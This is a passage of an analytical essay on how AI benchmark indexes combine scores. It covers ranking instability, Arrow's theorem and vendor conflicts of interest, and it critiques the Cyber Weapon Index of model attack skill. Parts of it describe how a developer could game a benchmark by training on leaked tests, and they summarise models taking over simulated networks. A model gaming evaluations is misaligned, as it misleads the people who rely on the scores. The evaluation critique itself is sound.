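Adding C moves B ahead of A, even though C finishes last. C's scores widen the range on the first and third tests from 6 points to 30, so A's lead on those tests counts for a fifth as much as before. The range on the second test stays at 10 points.

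Adding a test can also reverse the order. A's three scores add up to two points more than B's, so with equal weights and no rescaling, B would take first place if it beat A by more than two points on a fourth test. If the fourth test were also a flaw-finding test, with the same scores as the second, adding it would have the same effect as doubling the second test's weight.

### Research on combining benchmarks

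*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark of several tasks to an election in which the tasks vote on the models. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores. To disturb a benchmark without changing what it measures, they simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order, so in an average it works like giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of noise across tasks that changed the overall ranking most.

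Overall rankings changed more on benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently, with a correlation of 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks produced very different rankings, one model moved 86% of the greatest possible distance. On SuperGLUE, whose eight tasks produced mostly similar rankings, the largest move was 33%. These are worst cases, in which noise could replace nearly all of a task's answers. When noise could replace at most half of the answers, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move 45% of the possible distance.

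The reasoning about weights applies to three tests as well as to sixty, but the correlation may not hold for three, because the seven benchmarks behind it had between 6 and 57 tasks. Choosing tests that agree doesn't remove the trade-off, since an index of three interchangeable tests would be stable but no more informative than one of them.

Grading errors have the same effect as Zhang and Hardt's noise. Suppose the scores of A and B above are their true success rates, and the verifiers on the first and third tests reject 10% of correct work and accept 20% of incorrect work. Those errors shrink A's lead on each test from 6 points to 4.2. With equal weights, B then leads the index by 51.4 to 50.9.

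Some benchmarks combine rankings instead of scores, which avoids the problem of different scales. Zhang and Hardt apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for elections. It states that no rule for combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the order of two models should not depend on a third. Their version applies to comparisons with at least three tasks and three models, so it can cover an index of three tests that combines rankings, but not one that averages scores.

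*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by accuracy, speed and length of output on exam questions. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote among the measures had no winner. The same kind of cycle appeared in 51 of 57 exam subjects. When the researchers averaged ranks instead, adding one inaccurate but fairly fast model to the world history ranking dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

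These results apply directly to three measures, but accuracy and speed often conflict, whereas tests of finding and repairing flaws probably agree more. Gordienko and colleagues also identify patterns of rankings that rule out cycles. One such pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

Averages are also fairly easy to manipulate. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to bring a model to first place. The developer starts with the test where the model has the most to gain and continues until

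total gain ≥ number of tests × distance from first place

On a benchmark of 57 subjects, the median model needed to train on 16 subjects if the leaderboard averaged scores, and on 44.5 if it counted how often each model beat the others. The calculation favours the developer because it assumes a perfect score on every test the model trained on.

The formula also applies to three tests, although the medians do not. If the tests are equally weighted, a model that scores 30 on one of them could gain up to 70 points by memorising it, which would raise its index by up to about 23 points. A leak of the hardest test can therefore inflate the index most, because models have the most points left to gain on it.

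An evaluator can measure how much the weights matter by recalculating the ranking with different weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which scores how language models adapt their tone, acknowledges that its four constants were a matter of judgement. The same four models ranked highest under every alternative formula that combined its main measures. In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), a benchmark of code that records what a program does, the two best models kept their places under all the weightings tried, while closely matched models below them changed order. The leaders in CWE-bench were within three points of one another, so their order in an index could also change with the weights.

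### An index of attack skill

The American consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) publishes the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks models by their skill at attack. It is the plain average of two scores:

- The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without the source code.
- The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through an intrusion into a Windows network, from scouting to full administrative control. Models try this both with and without login details.

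Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the report that introduced the index in September, ranked 18 models. Five of them show how much the average can conceal:

| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of the network | 80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of the network | 49 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Control of the network | 38 |
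| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Movement between machines | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | First entry | 13 |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 have the same index value, but Kimi K3 was much better at finding flaws and Muse Spark 1.1 got further into the network. Someone worried about new flaws in widely used software would rank them differently from someone worried about stolen passwords.

Booz Allen presents such tests as an early warning of what attackers could do, and argues from the results that the United States should strengthen both its offence and defence. A rank in this index means little without a date, because the ranking changes. The company revised it once, on 9 September, and the updated edition of the report keeps the original table with a warning that an addendum supersedes parts of it. By 28 October the index covered 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 led.

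The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* uses the company's own findings to criticise the ranking. Booz Allen gave the models no tools beyond a computer that could run commands. When it connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, the model "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web describes this as closing the 67-point gap between the two models' index values. "Rivaled" may not mean equalled, but the result still shows that a ranking of bare models is a poor guide to what an attacker with good software could do.

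Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, likes the test's simplicity but objects that it omits costs, since an attack may cost more than it is worth to the attacker. He also assumes that nobody was defending the network. Booz Allen describes the network as defended and used intrusion sensors to verify the results, but a sensor can record an attack without anyone stopping it.

Refusals also make this index harder to interpret. In October, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks when Booz Allen didn't have specially approved accounts. The company marks such models with an asterisk.

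Costs are known for one simulated company network, which two OpenAI models took over in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to gain control, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. A single score would have hidden these differences. It would also have hidden that the models' safeguards were off, that no security team was there to respond, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended.

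### Why the two kinds of index should not be netted

Artificial Analysis designed its index for people choosing a model for security work, so a high score is a reason to pick that model. Booz Allen's index is for people preparing for attacks, who should read a high score as a warning. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show whether a model helps defenders more than attackers.

As with the repair and exploit scores compared earlier, the gap would partly reflect how hard each index's tests are.

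Both indexes also reward finding flaws, one in source code and the other in compiled programs. A new model that was better only at finding flaws could raise both scores equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged even though defenders and attackers had both gained a more capable tool.

Attackers and defenders also don't have to use the same model. A company might repair its file server with Claude and face an attacker who uses GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs on the attacker's own computer, where no provider monitors it. The company's risk depends on the best attack system available to anyone who might target it and on how many flaws remain in its software. A net score for Claude measures neither. Subtracting Epoch AI's combined cyber index, which consists mostly of attack tests, would be no better.

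### Who writes the tests?

Collinear AI and Vercel, which contributed private tests to the Artificial Analysis index, both have products closely related to what those tests measure. The index's advisers, NVIDIA and IBM, develop AI models. Even an honest adviser can influence an index by recommending tests of skills that its own products happen to have. Booz Allen has a similar interest, since it launched the Cyber Weapon Index in the same press release as Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attacks (Booz Allen, 2026).

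Private tests make these interests harder to assess. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, which matters most for a test with low scores, such as DeepsecBench. But it prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key or a selection of tasks that favors one supplier. The tasks are also not completely secret, because the contributor knows them and an evaluator who runs a model through its developer's service sends them to that developer.

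An evaluator that hides its tasks can still allow some outside checking. It could let an independent reviewer inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, and it could publish old tasks as it replaces them. CWE-bench already publishes 40% of its tasks, so other researchers can at least check the method on those.

Vendors still contribute things that a university group would struggle to provide. Vercel supplied confirmed flaws from a real application, and Collinear AI built 250 tasks with their own tests and reference patches. The security company SpecterOps helped the AI Security Institute build its simulated network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Companies also find one another's mistakes, as OpenZeppelin did with EVMbench. They have a commercial reason to keep a test up to date, which is valuable when new models make tests too easy within months.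 Vendors should be allowed to take part despite their conflict of interest, provided they disclose it and others check their work.

### Rankings in vendors' publicity

Companies also use benchmark rankings to sell their systems. In August 2026, TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, announced a 97% success rate on CyberGym, ahead of a previous best of 93.2% (TrendAI, 2026). At that rate, about 45 of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks remain unsolved.

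The system behind this score uses seven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, so the score can't show that TrendAI has a better model than any of those companies. Comparing it with a single model's score mixes the effects of the models, the harness and the number of attempts. TrendAI disclosed the number of models and published an account of its method. A buyer would also need to know what each task cost and how well the best single model did in the same harness.

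CyberGym is particularly favourable to such combinations, because a system can run the PoCs from all its models and discard most of the failures.

TrendAI also claims more in its announcement than the benchmark supports. It describes a system that discovers flaws, validates them and produces "virtual patches", which block attacks before the vulnerable program is fixed. The 97% score is strong evidence that the system can write PoCs from descriptions of known flaws, but it doesn't measure how well the system finds flaws without a description or repairs them.

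### What an index should publish

Some evaluators already publish part of what readers need. Artificial Analysis plots each part of its index against cost and marks safety blocks. Booz Allen gives its formula and keeps earlier rankings available. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyses benchmarks that let users request their own weights, which would suit security teams with different needs. But more detailed scores also give developers more information they can use to tune a model to a hidden test.

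For a repair index, a useful publication would include:

- The score on each part, the weights and the reason for them, and the ranking under other plausible weights.
- A margin of error for the index and for the gaps between leading models. With margins of about seven points on 120 repair tasks and eight on 131 crash tasks, an equally weighted index of three parts has a margin of at least √(7² + 8²)/3, or about 3.5 points. A's lead over B was 0.7.
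- The number of safety blocks in each part, the type of access the evaluator had, and the score with blocks counted as failures and with them excluded.
- The cost and time per task, with a definition of "task", the harness, and the number of attempts.
- The version of every test and model, the date of the run, and recalculated scores for older models whenever a part changes.
- What each contributor and adviser sells, which model developers are their customers, and who has seen the private tasks.
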